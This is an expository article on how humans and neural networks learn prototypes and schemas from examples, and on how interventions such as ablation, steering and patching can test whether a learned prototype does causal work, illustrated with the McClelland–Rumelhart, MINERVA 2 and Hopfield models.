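# How neural networks extract prototypes and schemas from examples, and whether these do causal work

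## Prototypes, schemas, and what it takes for one to be a cause

A prototype is the central tendency of a category, roughly the average of its members, and need not be a member itself. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths change as it trains on examples. A network trained on many similar examples usually comes to respond strongly to their prototype, even when the prototype was not among them. People do the same, and psychologists began studying the effect in the 1960s, before the builders of neural networks took it up.

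It is harder to say what the effect shows about how a learner works internally. A network may behave as if it had stored a general pattern because some part of it holds that pattern and drives the behaviour. Or the pattern may be only an observer's summary of what many small connections do together. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, because an engineer can alter the pattern directly only if some part of the network holds it.

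### The dot-pattern experiments

The psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the classic experiments in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968) and *Retention of Abstract Ideas* (1970). They took a few patterns of dots as prototypes, made distorted copies of each by shifting the dots at random, and had people learn which copies belonged together. Each copy is an exemplar, a single training example of a category. The learners did not see the prototypes until the test.

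Robbins, Barresi and colleagues (1978), in *The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge in abstract category learning*, describe the full procedure for generating dot patterns. The experimenter makes a prototype by placing nine dots at random in a 30-by-30 grid, then distorts it by moving each dot a random distance. At the level of distortion they used, each dot has a 20% chance of staying put, a 30% chance of moving to one of the eight adjoining cells, a 40% chance of moving to one of the sixteen cells surrounding those, and a 10% chance of moving farther. The average displacement is 1.91 cells. The resulting patterns look like loose clouds of dots, and two distortions of the same prototype do not obviously belong together.

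People nevertheless learn to sort the copies, and afterwards they sort the prototype well too. In their 1968 abstract (reprinted by Psychology Software Tools), Posner and Keele reported that people classified the unseen prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, lists the routine findings of later experiments: among new patterns, people classify the prototype best, then mild distortions, then severe ones; they classify patterns from training better than new distortions; and they classify new patterns better when the category has more training exemplars.

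People also mistake the prototype for something they have seen. In a progress report, *Coding Systems in Perception and Cognition*, Posner (1968) described an experiment by his colleague Frost in which people looked at a long series of dot patterns and judged each one old or new. After seeing several distortions of a prototype, people called the prototype itself "old" as often as they correctly recognised patterns that had appeared. Frost used few distortions and found no clear difference between two levels of distortion, so the result is more suggestive than precise.

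The same report describes follow-up work that complicates Posner and Keele's 1968 finding that people who trained on more varied exemplars were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. In the follow-up work, training on varied exemplars made people accept more patterns as members of the category, whether or not they belonged there. Some of the gain may therefore come from a looser category boundary rather than a better grasp of the category's centre.

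The 1970 experiments added a delay, with half of the learners tested straight after training and half a week later. In the immediate test, people did better on the exemplars they had studied than on the prototypes and the new distortions. After a week that advantage had shrunk a good deal, because performance had fallen more on the studied exemplars than on the other patterns. Posner reported that his group had replicated the effect and that a University of Minnesota team had obtained similar results with the same materials.

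Hock and Schmelzkopf (1980), in *The abstraction of schematic representations from photographs of real-world scenes*, carried the design over to photographs of a street intersection, and their figures show the size such an effect can have. People learned to sort photographs by which of four spots the camera had stood on. Among those who did not know the intersection, the group that took the test at once misplaced 18.2% of the photographs they had studied and 33.9% of new ones. In the group that waited a week the error rates were 34.9% and 37.0%. Guessing would have produced 75% errors. So the specific advantage of having seen a photograph had nearly gone, and a usable grasp of the layout remained. (A street has no hidden average photograph, so this is evidence about forgetting and general knowledge, and not about prototypes as such.)

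People sometimes categorise a prototype they have never seen more accurately than the exemplars they studied. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 participants memorised which habitat went with each of a set of animals, without being asked to look for a general pattern. They later gave the right habitat for 68% of those animals and for 60% of new ones. They were more accurate still on the prototype animals, which they had never seen, scoring an estimated 7 to 17 percentage points higher than on the studied animals.

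### A stored summary, or many stored examples

Psychologists have offered two explanations. In the first, the learner works out the central tendency during training and stores it as a summary. The learner then classifies a new pattern by the summary it most resembles, and classifies the prototype well because it matches the summary almost exactly. This explanation fits the effect of delay if the summary fades more slowly than the memories of single exemplars.

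In the rival explanation, the learner needs no summary. It stores each exemplar separately and compares each new pattern with all of them at once. The prototype should still draw a strong response, even though it was never stored, because it is close to every exemplar. Suppose a pattern has eight features, each present or absent, and every exemplar differs from the prototype in two of them. The prototype then matches every exemplar on six features. A new distortion that differs from the prototype in two features matches an exemplar on only four if the exemplar's two changes are in different features.

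Posner and Keele tried to address this difficulty by including new distortions that were, on average, as far from the studied exemplars as the prototype was. People still did better on the prototype. Posner and Keele had used city-block distance, which adds the number of cells across to the number of cells up. Robbins and colleagues objected to this measure because there was reason to think that straight-line distance better matches how people judge similarity. For example, a dot that moves three cells across and three up and a dot that moves six cells straight across have both moved six cells by the city-block measure, but their straight-line distances are about 4.2 and 6. Robbins and colleagues argued that, by the straight-line measure, the prototype was closer to the studied exemplars than the new distortions were, so the exemplar explanation would predict its advantage.

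In their own experiment, Robbins and colleagues tried to separate exemplar knowledge from abstract knowledge by breaking up the categories. People learned four distortions of each of two prototypes, and then the experimenters reversed the correct answer for half of the patterns. Someone who relies on memories of single exemplars should err mostly on the reversed patterns, while someone with only a general sense of the category can't tell which patterns were reversed and should err equally on both kinds. With no delay, reversed patterns accounted for 67% of the errors, against 57% in a comparison group that saw new distortions and so couldn't have remembered them. With a delay of 24 or 72 hours, people erred equally on both kinds, though they could still sort the patterns into the original categories before the reversal began. Robbins and colleagues concluded that some abstract knowledge had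 survived but that people were no longer using exemplar knowledge.

That reading is reasonable, but the learner's behaviour is not enough to establish what is stored inside. Stored exemplars can lose their individual details and still, taken together, favour what they had in common. Hintzman showed by simulation that a store of separate exemplars reproduces even the difference in forgetting. Posner and Keele themselves wrote in 1968 that it was unclear whether people abstract the general pattern during training or only when they first see it in the test.

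The word "schema" is older and has been used more widely. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised it in *Remembering* (1932). He had English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story, and found that they dropped or altered the parts that made little sense to them and filled gaps with what they would have expected. He argued that remembering is largely reconstruction, guided by an organised mass of past experience that he called a schema. In current usage, a schema is a general pattern of what goes with what, with default values for whatever is not given. Someone who hears that a friend ate at a restaurant will assume there was a menu and a bill unless told otherwise. Posner and Keele used "schema" and "prototype" for the same thing, but it is useful to distinguish them. A prototype is a single central pattern, while a schema also covers how the parts depend on one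 another, so a change in one part changes the defaults for the rest. Learning that the restaurant was a street stall, for example, changes what the listener assumes about the rest of the meal.

The prototype an experimenter starts from is not quite the average of the exemplars a learner sees, and Hintzman pointed out that the learner's average is the one that counts. If the shifts of a dot are independent and favour no direction, averaging four distortions divides the typical shift by the square root of four, which is two. With shifts of 1.91 cells, each dot in the learner's average would be roughly one cell from its place in the experimenter's pattern. This gap shrinks as the number of exemplars grows.

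### How a network learns from examples

We can look inside a neural network. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which changes from one input to the next. Each connection between two units has an adjustable strength, its weight. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, then adds up the products. Most networks then pass the total through a function that bends or limits it. For the dot task, one set of units could stand for the cells of the grid, active where there is a dot, and two output units could stand for the answers A and B. Everything such a network retains from training is stored in its weights.

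The simplest rule for changing weights takes its name from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. The Hebb rule changes a weight in proportion to the product of the two units' activities:

Δw = η · r · s

Here Δw is the change in the weight, s is the activity of the sending unit, r is the activity of the receiving unit, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the steps.

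For example, a receiving unit has two incoming connections. The sending units have activities 1 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. The receiving unit's activity is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Hebb rule adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 to the first weight and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the second. The weights become 0.24 and 0.42, and the same input now produces an activity of 0.45.

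The delta rule needs a target, a value that the receiving unit ought to have reached. It changes a weight in proportion to the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's activity:

Δw = η · (t − r) · s

where t is the target. Let the target for the same unit be 1. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the changes are 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. The weights become 0.26 and 0.43, the activity rises to 0.475, and the error falls to 0.525.

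The two rules give similar results after a single step but diverge with repetition. If the same input arrives ten times, the Hebb rule takes the activity to about 1.30, and the activity keeps growing for as long as the input is repeated. The delta rule takes it to about 0.84, in steps that shrink as the activity nears the target. Training by error therefore changes the network most where its error is largest and leaves it unchanged where its output is already correct. Networks with many layers use an extension of the same idea, backpropagation, which calculates how the error at the output depends on each weight and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

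Both rules store every exemplar as changes to the same set of weights, and these changes add together. This is called superposition of traces. Suppose that ten exemplars of category A all have a dot near the upper left corner. All ten then shift the weights from those cells towards answer A. A dot that strayed in one exemplar shifts the weights from its cell only once, and other exemplars may shift them the other way. The summed weights therefore mostly reflect what the exemplars share.

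The psychologists' two explanations fit this arrangement badly, because the network stores neither a separate summary nor separate exemplars. Philosophers disagree about whether anything stored in this way can count as a distinct cause. Saying that such a network "has a schema" could mean several things.

### Three claims about causes

Suppose a network has learned to sort dot patterns into A and B, and it sorts the prototype of A with high confidence despite never having seen it. Someone who says the network's schema for A is causally active could mean any of three things.

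The mildest claim is that the weights that carry the regularity cause the behaviour. If those weights were reset to their values before training, the network would stop sorting correctly. Some version of this claim is true of most trained networks, because a network has only its weights to compute with. It can still be false of a particular set of weights, such as those in a part of the network that doesn't affect the answer. The claim also doesn't imply that the schema is a single thing, since the same weights may carry the quirks of individual exemplars and much else.

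A stronger claim is that, while the network works on a pattern, it enters a distinct internal state that stands for the schema, and that this state leads to the answer. The state has to be much the same for all patterns of type A, however the dots have moved, but it may be spread across many units. The activity of a hundred units is a list of a hundred numbers, or a point in a hundred-dimensional space. The state may correspond to a position along one direction in that space, meaning one fixed mixture of increases and decreases across the units. It may instead correspond to a position in a subspace, which is defined by a set of directions, usually far fewer than the number of units. If the claim is right, putting the network into the A state while it is receiving a B pattern should make it answer A.

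The strongest claim is that the state is also separable, meaning that an experimenter can change or remove it without disturbing the other things the network has learned. If the schema for A is removed, the network should still recognise B patterns as well as before. A state can drive behaviour without being separable. For example, the direction that leads to answer A might also encode how many dots lie in the left half of the grid, a count the network might use for another task. Moving the network's activity along that direction would then change the sorting as the schema predicts, but it would also disrupt the counting. Separability is a matter of degree, and any judgment about it depends on how many other abilities the experimenter tested.

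All of these differ from a description that only predicts what the network does. An observer could average the exemplars on paper, measure how far each new pattern is from that average, and find that the network's confidence falls smoothly with distance. That curve might predict every answer the network gives, but it would do so equally well whether the network had a distinct state for the schema, had a few thousand weights that happened to produce the same decline in confidence, or stored every exemplar separately.

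### Testing for causes inside a network

The philosopher James Woodward gave the most widely used account of the difference between causing something and only predicting it in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, one thing is a cause of another if changing it from outside, with other relevant things held fixed, would change the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm very well, but pushing its needle down by hand would not cause one, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure and neither acts on the other. To count as a test, the push must set the needle regardless of the air pressure, and it must not affect the weather by some other route, as lighting a large fire under the barometer might.

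Woodward calls such a change an intervention. For a network, an intervention is a deliberate change to some part of it, made to see what else changes. A schema is causally active if changing it, with the rest held fixed as far as possible, changes behaviour as the schema predicts. Filling a layer of units with random numbers will also change behaviour, but it shows only that the layer was in use. Evidence that a schema is causally active must show the specific change the schema predicts, such as more A answers with the defaults that belong to A, and not just more mistakes.

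Causal claims are much easier to test in networks than in brains. An experimenter can run the same input through a network twice, change one number inside the network the second time, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. Studies of human learners can seldom do this. In the brain-imaging study *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations in a perceptual single-category task*, people learned twelve distortions of a nine-dot prototype, and their brain activity matched both the prototype and exemplar explanations. But because a scanner only records activity, the scans leave open whether the prototype representation, the exemplar representation or both produced people's answers.

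Researchers usually look for a pattern in a network by training a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the input's category from the activity of some units. If the probe succeeds, those units carry information about the category, but this does not show that the network uses it. Suppose two units in the middle of a network each have activity +1 for A patterns and −1 for B patterns. The connection from one unit to the output has a weight of 1, and the connection from the other has a weight of 0. A probe can read the category from either unit without error, but changing the activity of the unit with zero weight would not change any of the network's answers. A powerful enough probe can also compute the category itself from raw information about the dots that passes through the units unchanged.

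Researchers therefore change things, and four tools recur in work on trained networks.

- **Removing a part** (ablation). An experimenter sets one group of units to zero and finds that the network no longer recognises A patterns but still recognises B patterns.
- **Adding a direction to the activity** (steering). If two units average 0.8 and 0.2 on A patterns, and 0.3 and 0.7 on B patterns, the direction from B to A is +0.5 and −0.5. Adding half of it to an undecided state of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the network should now answer A.
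- **Swapping activity between two runs** (patching). The experimenter records a layer's activity while the network looks at an A pattern, copies it into the same layer during a run on a B pattern, and checks whether the answer switches to A.
- **Removing training examples.** The experimenter trains the network again from the same starting weights, without the most distorted exemplars, and compares how the two networks respond to the prototype.

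Each tool can mislead. Removing a part that contributes to the network's output may have no effect if another part does the same job. For example, if two units both push towards the right answer and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and only removing both reveals what they do. Setting units to zero may also put the network in a state that never arises in normal running, so that this state causes the damage rather than the loss of the schema. Many researchers therefore set the units to their average activity instead.

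Steering has a similar weakness. A large enough push can force a network to give almost any answer, including by routes it does not normally use. Steering is convincing evidence when a push of ordinary size changes the answer and pushes of the same size in random directions do not. Patching copies everything the activity encodes about the donor pattern, including the positions of its individual dots. If the answer switches, the cause may be the schema or the details of that one exemplar. Experimenters can narrow this down by using many different donors or by copying only the part of the activity in the suspected subspace.

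Unlike the other tools, removing training examples can show very directly which examples gave rise to the general pattern, but it does not locate the pattern in the trained network or establish that a distinct state carries it. Because any smaller training set may weaken learning, the result should be compared with a network trained with the same number of examples removed at random.

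## A memory network that learns dogs, cats and bagels

*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a network that stores every experience as changes to one set of weights. The network favours an average pattern, much as Posner and Keele's learners did with dots, but it can also retain individual exemplars. It is small enough that a reader can work out by hand how the general pattern arises.

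### How the network stores a pattern

Every unit in the network has a connection to every other unit and none to itself. Each unit also receives an external input of +1 or −1 from outside the network, so a pattern is a list of plus and minus ones, one for each unit. The other units supply an internal input, the weighted sum of their activations. The unit adds the two inputs to get a total, n, which drives its activation, a, up or down while decay pulls it back towards zero. When n is positive, the activation changes at each tick of the simulation by

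Δa = E · n · (1 − a) − D · a

where E sets the rate of excitation and D the rate of decay. When n is negative, the factor (1 − a) becomes (1 + a), so activations stay between −1 and +1. Since each unit's activation alters the input to all the others, the network takes a while to settle. McClelland and Rumelhart let it run for 50 ticks, which was more than enough.

Only then do the weights change. The pattern itself provides the target for the delta rule, because each unit's internal input ought to match its external input:

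Δw = η · (external input − internal input) · s

As before, s is the activity of the sending unit and η is the learning rate. The change brings the two inputs closer together, so that the rest of a familiar pattern can later fill in a missing part. In the category simulations, most of each change then fades, but a small fixed fraction is permanent. The latest experience therefore has a large but brief effect, while every earlier one still has a small effect.

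In the smallest demonstration, eight units learned the pattern + − + − + + − −. At first all the weights were zero and every unit settled at a strength of 0.5. After ten presentations the strength was 0.7. The formula gives these figures if excitation and decay have equal rates. A unit's activation, a, stops changing when n(1 − a) = a, where n is its net input, so a = n/(n + 1). An external input of 1 produces an activation of 0.5, and a matching internal input raises n to 2 and the activation to 0.67. Given only the first four elements, the network filled in the other four with the right signs, at a strength of 0.4. When the last element had the wrong sign, input from the other units reduced its activation to 0.1.

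Training left weights of equal size on all the connections, positive between units with the same sign in the pattern and negative between units with opposite signs. The network then learned a second pattern, + + − − − + − +, which matches the first at units 1, 4, 6 and 7 and has the opposite sign at the other four. Both patterns give units 1 and 4 opposite signs, so both make the weight between them more negative. Units 1 and 2 have opposite signs in the first pattern and the same sign in the second, so the two changes to their weight cancel. Of the 28 pairs of units, 12 end up with a doubled weight and 16 with a weight of zero.

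The network nevertheless strengthens and completes both patterns. The surviving weights, which all serve both patterns, link units 1, 4, 6 and 7 into one group and units 2, 3, 5 and 8 into another. Reversing the activations of the second group turns one pattern into the other. When only one pattern is stored, activating any single unit retrieves a weak copy of the whole pattern, but when both are stored, activating unit 1 retrieves only the half they share. To select between them, the cue must include a unit from the second group.

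### Fifty dogs, each seen once

McClelland and Rumelhart next imagined a little boy who sees many dogs, each only once and each with a different name. They used 24 units, 8 for the name and 16 for the dog's appearance. The prototype dog was a random list of 16 values, each +1 or -1. For each of 50 dogs, the simulation flipped the sign of each value with a probability of 0.2, so the typical dog differed from the prototype in about three values. Each dog also got a new random name.

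After training, the network completed the prototype well and responded to it more strongly than to any of its distortions. It had not learned to link the prototype to any of the names.

The procedure could have produced an exact copy of the prototype. The probability that a dog had none of its 16 possible flips was 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.028, so the chance of at least one exact copy among the 50 dogs was about 76%. One such dog would hardly matter, because it would leave a residue no larger than the others did.

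The prototype emerges by averaging over the dogs. If two visual elements have the same sign in the prototype, then in any one dog both keep their signs with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both flip with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree with probability 0.68 and disagree, because exactly one has flipped, with probability 0.32. Dogs in which they agree push the weight between them in the prototype's direction, and dogs in which they disagree push it the other way, so the expected push is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 times a full push. For any flip probability p, this factor is (1 − 2p)².

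Over 50 dogs, the expected sum of these pushes is 50 × 0.36 = 18, and the actual sum typically differs from that by √(50 × (1 − 0.36²)), or about 6.6. Between a visual unit and a name unit, the expected sum is zero and the typical scatter is √50, or about 7.1. With 200 dogs, the expected visual sum would be 72 and its scatter only about 13, because the contribution from what the dogs share grows in proportion to their number, while the noise grows with the square root of that number.

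The same arithmetic explains the stronger response to the prototype. Sixteen units form 120 pairs, and in the prototype all of them match the weights. In a dog with three flipped elements, 3 × 13 = 39 pairs conflict with the weights and the other 81 match, for a net of 42 compared with the prototype's 120. Its units therefore support one another about a third as much as the prototype's units do.

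This calculation treats all pushes as equally large, as the Hebb rule would for patterns of equal strength. Under the delta rule, the pushes shrink as the network's predictions improve, so the weights level off. The last few dogs also leave some unevenness in the weights because no later dogs have corrected it, and McClelland and Rumelhart saw this unevenness in their network.

### Several categories in one set of weights

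For the next simulation they made three visual prototypes. The dog and the cat matched on 12 of their 16 elements, and the bagel was unrelated to both. Each prototype had an eight-element name unrelated to the other two names. They trained the network on 50 rounds of one dog, one cat and one bagel, flipping each element of the names and appearances with a probability of 0.1. Afterwards each name retrieved the right visual prototype, with every sign correct, and each visual prototype retrieved the right name.

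This depended on the delta rule. The dog and cat patterns agree on 12 elements and disagree on 4, which gives an overlap of (12 − 4)/16, or one half. A network that only added up Hebbian weight changes would therefore respond to the cat's appearance with the cat's name plus half of the dog's. The delta rule corrects this error by making the names depend less on the shared elements and more on the four that differ. A cue that contains only shared elements still produces a blend of dog and cat.

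The network formed the categories even without names. When McClelland and Rumelhart set the name inputs to zero and repeated the training, it could still complete each visual prototype from four of its elements. The elements common to dog and cat were restored with activations of 0.3 to 0.4, but those that distinguished the two reached only 0.1 to 0.2. Nothing in the training identified dogs, cats and bagels as separate categories, and the network never had to sort a pattern before averaging it with similar ones.

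In the last of these simulations, the boy knows a neighbour's dog, Rover, and his grandmother's dog, Fido. He also sees other dogs in the park, which his father simply calls "dog". Rover and Fido were fixed distortions of the prototype, shown repeatedly, while each dog in the park was a new distortion. After 50 rounds, the network recalled the prototype when given the name "dog", and the individual dogs when given "Rover" and "Fido". When given the appearance of the prototype, Rover or Fido, it recalled the matching name.

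Rover differed from the prototype in only one visual element. The delta rule had built strong weights from that element to the name units that distinguish "Rover" from "dog". The network averages out an oddity that occurs in one dog, but it learns one that always comes with the name "Rover", because that pairing is a regularity.

### When the prototype wins

People may do better on the prototype or on the exemplars they studied, depending on the training. McClelland and Rumelhart tested their network against experiments by Whittlesea, who had people copy letter strings that were distortions of a prototype string. The learners then tried to identify briefly flashed strings, and Whittlesea measured how much their accuracy per letter had improved from before the training. In their simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart used four units for each of five letters and measured how much the network's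 response strengthened.

Three of the simulated conditions show what matters:

| Training strings | Gain for the prototype | Gain for the trained strings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strings, each one letter from the prototype | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 5 strings, each two letters away, shown three times | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 15 strings, each two letters away, shown once | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The prototype wins unless the exemplars are few and distant from it, in which case individual exemplars win. The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative, because both conditions have 15 presentations at the same distance from the prototype. They differ only in the variety of the strings, and this reverses the result.

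Whittlesea did not test the prototypes or run the first condition, so his data support this pattern only indirectly. After training on five distant strings, people gained 0.23 on those strings and 0.19 on new strings closer to the prototype. After training on fifteen different strings, both gains were about 0.16. Wherever people's gains differed within an experiment, the simulated gains differed in the same direction, but the sizes did not always match. When the training strings were three letters from the prototype, people gained 0.19 on them and 0.16 on strings one letter away. The simulated gains were 0.30 and 0.14, a much larger advantage for the trained strings.

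Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, the report behind their 1984 journal article, had already worked out the effect of number for a simpler network that learns by the Hebb rule. They wrote each exemplar as the category's mean, p, plus a deviation, d. After n exemplars the network has stored the sum

n · p + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If the deviations are independent, the part in brackets grows only with the square root of n. After one exemplar, the memory is just that exemplar, but after 24 the ratio of the mean to the noise is √24, or nearly five, times as high.

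They also tested people on categories with 1, 6 and 24 exemplars, showing each category 24 times in all so that people practiced each one equally. Everyone classified the studied pattern in the one-exemplar category correctly every time. As the number of exemplars rose, accuracy fell for studied patterns and rose for the prototype and other new patterns.

To explain the effect of distance, Knapp and Anderson represented each dot as a peak of activity that falls off exponentially with distance. Suppose that in four exemplars the same dot lands at the four corners of a square, each at a distance x from its place in the prototype. Here x is measured in length constants, and activity falls to about 37% of its peak over one length constant. The summed activity is 4e⁻ˣ at the prototype's position and 1 + 2e^(−√2·x) + e^(−2x) at each corner. When x is 0.5, these are 2.43 and 2.35, so activity is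 highest at the prototype's position, although no dot appeared there. When x is 2, they are 0.54 and 1.14, so the corners are higher. The two values are equal when x is 0.692.

The model classifies by comparing whole patterns of activity, and by that measure the prototype keeps its advantage at somewhat longer distances. Knapp and Anderson estimated the length constant from a separate experiment in which people rated how similar two dot patterns looked. They used the same value in the category simulation, which makes the simulation's agreement with the classification results more convincing. Their dots had moved about 1.7 length constants on average, close to where the model gives the prototype its greatest advantage. Knapp and Anderson estimated that the dots in an earlier experiment by Homa and colleagues had moved about four length constants. The model predicts no prototype advantage over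 studied patterns at that distance, and Homa's group found none.

The 1985 network did less well in an independent test. *A Connectionist Model of Category Size Effects During Learning* (Breen, 1989) examined how people learned categories of three, six and nine dot patterns. They were more accurate on the larger categories both early and late in training. The network also began with stronger responses to the nine-member category, but the three-member category soon overtook it because fewer patterns were interfering with one another. When Breen added output units that learned the category labels, the larger categories stayed ahead, as they had with people. Half of the trials came from the nine-member category, so extra practice with its label may explain much of the advantage. The rerun also shows that how well a network reproduces a pattern is a poor guide to how well it would name the pattern's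 category.

### The same effects from separate traces

A network can generalise from stored examples without storing the generalisation itself. In *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics*, McClelland (1981) built a network with a separate unit for each of 27 invented members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, and linked each unit to that person's age group, education, marital status and other properties. Activating "Jets" made the network settle on a single man in his twenties with a junior high school education, although no individual Jet had all three properties. When McClelland deleted the link between a Jet called Lance and his occupation, burglar, the network filled it in from the men most like him, as a schema would supply a default value.

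McClelland and Rumelhart later objected that models of this kind are inconsistent about abstraction, because a single unit for Lance already combines every meeting with Lance. A consistent version would store each meeting separately, and Hintzman built such a model, MINERVA 2.

In MINERVA 2, each experience adds a new trace, a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0 for unknown. The model compares a cue with every trace at once. For each trace, it counts the features that match the cue, subtracts the mismatches, and divides by the number of relevant features. It then cubes this similarity to get the trace's activation, so a trace with a similarity of 0.8 counts 64 times as much as one with 0.2, instead of four times. Finally, the model multiplies each trace's features by its activation and adds up the results to get what Hintzman called the echo.

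He stored three categories with 3, 6 and 9 exemplars. Each exemplar was its category's prototype with four of the 13 visual features reversed. When the cue was a category's name, the echo resembled the prototype, with average correlations of 0.62 for 3 exemplars, 0.73 for 6 and 0.79 for 9. In one case with nine exemplars, the echo had only one feature wrong, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored trace was.

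MINERVA 2, which stores each example separately, also explains why people's advantage on studied exemplars shrinks over time. A studied exemplar gets most of its support from one perfectly matching trace, while the prototype gets moderate support from several traces. When Hintzman randomly erased three quarters of the stored features, performance on the prototype declined less because its support was redundant. He pointed out that two models without separate storage, McClelland and Rumelhart's and Knapp and Anderson's, had not accounted for this difference in forgetting.

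McClelland and Rumelhart had already replied to this kind of theory in 1985. They argued that both approaches add traces together, theirs at storage and the rival at retrieval, and that nobody had produced evidence that the traces stay separate in between. Separate storage also seems to need unlimited room. Their 24-unit network has 24 × 23 = 552 weights however many dogs it is trained on, while separate traces of 50 dogs need 50 × 24 = 1,200 numbers, and each new dog adds 24 more.

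Their other argument was that their network learns by correcting its errors. What it learns from an experience depends on what it already predicts, whereas existing trace models stored a copy of each experience. People learn better from spaced practice than from massed practice. McClelland and Rumelhart took this as a sign of error correction, since someone who has partly forgotten the material has more left to learn from the next trial.

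They conceded, however, that the two approaches made the same predictions for most of their simulations. To see how close the approaches are, suppose that a memory holds two traces, (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1), and that the cue is (+1, +1, 0), with the third feature unknown. If we leave out the cube and the division, the cue's match is 2 with the first trace and 0 with the second, so separate storage gives the third feature the value 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.

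Storing the same traces as Hebb changes gives a weight of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 from the first feature to the third, and a weight of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 from the second to the third. The cue then gives the third feature the value 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Both methods do the same multiplications and additions in a different order, so they give the same result for any number of traces and any cue.

Hintzman answered this point by noting that MINERVA 2 cubes each trace's similarity, which a memory can't do once it has added its traces into weights between pairs of units. The cube helps with real data, because people can learn categories that no weighted sum of separate features could sort. The 1985 network can't learn these categories if each feature has its own units. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed units that respond to combinations of features, but admitted they had no principled way to choose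 the combinations.

A summed memory could, however, imitate the cubing of similarities if it used combinations of features. If the traces are complete, the cube of a similarity expands into products of three features, and a memory with a weight from every triple of features to every feature can store the sums in advance. For MINERVA 2's 23 features, this would take 23⁴, or 279,841, weights, many of them duplicates. Hintzman thought that a summed memory with a reasonable number of combinations might behave much like MINERVA 2.

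Evidence that people learn by error correction also doesn't show whether they store the results separately or merge them. Every delta-rule change is a product of two lists, the errors of the receiving units and the activities of the sending units. A system could store each pair of lists as a separate trace, combine them only at retrieval, and still behave exactly like the network.

Behaviour can still rule out particular models. A memory that stored only averages could not tell Rover from the typical dog. It also could not explain why people identify strings they have studied better than new ones equally close to the prototype. Limits on capacity might be evidence against a store that keeps everything, though not against one that forgets. But for any memory that adds up its traces in advance, there is a store of separate traces that responds to every cue in the same way, so distinguishing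 the two would require examining how the memories are stored. Deleting one trace from MINERVA 2 removes one experience and leaves the others intact, whereas no single connection in the 1985 network holds one particular dog.

### A "functional equivalent" of a prototype

McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that their network develops the "functional equivalent" of abstract representations, including prototypes, rules and logogens. A logogen is a hypothetical detector for a single word, which becomes easier to trigger each time the person recognises the word. The network has no such detectors, but it responded faster and more strongly to new distortions of familiar patterns than to unfamiliar ones. A recent presentation helped further, and it helped more when the test pattern was identical to the one just shown than when it was another distortion of the same prototype. A simple word detector would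 not make that distinction, and McClelland and Rumelhart presented their model as an alternative to such theories, not as a way of implementing them.

"Functional equivalent" is therefore an approximate claim about behaviour, compatible with both weak and strong views of what the prototype does inside the network. The weights that carry the prototype certainly cause the behaviour, since they all start at zero and the network completes nothing until they change. The prototype also occurs as a distinct internal state. When the network is given only the name "dog", its 16 visual units settle into the prototype's pattern, and McClelland and Rumelhart envisaged larger systems in which one such network passes its activity on to others. While the units are in that state, the prototype is more than an observer's summary. Hintzman similarly suggested that a schema may be a temporary structure that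 forms when a cue arrives, and neither model needs to have stored a prototype for one to become active.

The simulations did not test whether this state causes anything further. In a single network of this kind, the completed pattern is the response, so there is no later step to observe.

The prototype probably can't be separated from the individual dogs in the simulation with Rover and Fido. Rover differs from the prototype in one of 16 visual elements, so 105 of the 120 relations between pairs of elements are the same for both. Weakening the connections that store the typical dog would therefore also remove most of the network's memory of Rover.

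## When an unseen prototype becomes a stable state

The dog network settles into its prototype, but its arithmetic is too complicated for us to work out exactly which patterns it can settle into, or from how far away. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simpler network for which both questions have fairly exact answers. In a Hopfield network, a prototype that was never among the training examples can become an attractor, a stable state toward which activity moves from nearby states.

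### The energy of a Hopfield network

Every unit in a Hopfield network has one of two values, +1 or −1, and every pair of units has a connection with the same weight in both directions. The Hebb rule sets the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = (1/N) · Σ x_i x_j

where N is the number of units, x_i is the value of unit i in a stored pattern, and the sum runs over all the stored patterns. No unit connects to itself.

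To retrieve a pattern, an experimenter sets the units to a starting state, such as a damaged copy of the pattern, and then updates them one at a time. Unit i sums its weighted inputs, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, where s_j is the current value of unit j. The unit becomes +1 if h_i is positive, becomes −1 if h_i is negative, and keeps its value if h_i is zero. Retrieval ends when no update would change any unit.

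Hopfield proved that it always does end. He gave each state of the network a number called its energy:

E = −½ · Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The sum runs over every ordered pair of units, so each pair appears twice and the ½ corrects for that. The terms that contain unit i add up to −s_i h_i. If the unit switches, the energy changes by 2 s_i h_i, where s_i is the value before the switch. A unit switches only when its value and its input have opposite signs, so this change is negative. Every switch therefore lowers the energy, and since the network has a finite number of states, the switching must stop. The network of room schemas that psychologists built a few years later uses much the same quantity as this energy, with the sign reversed, under the name "goodness".

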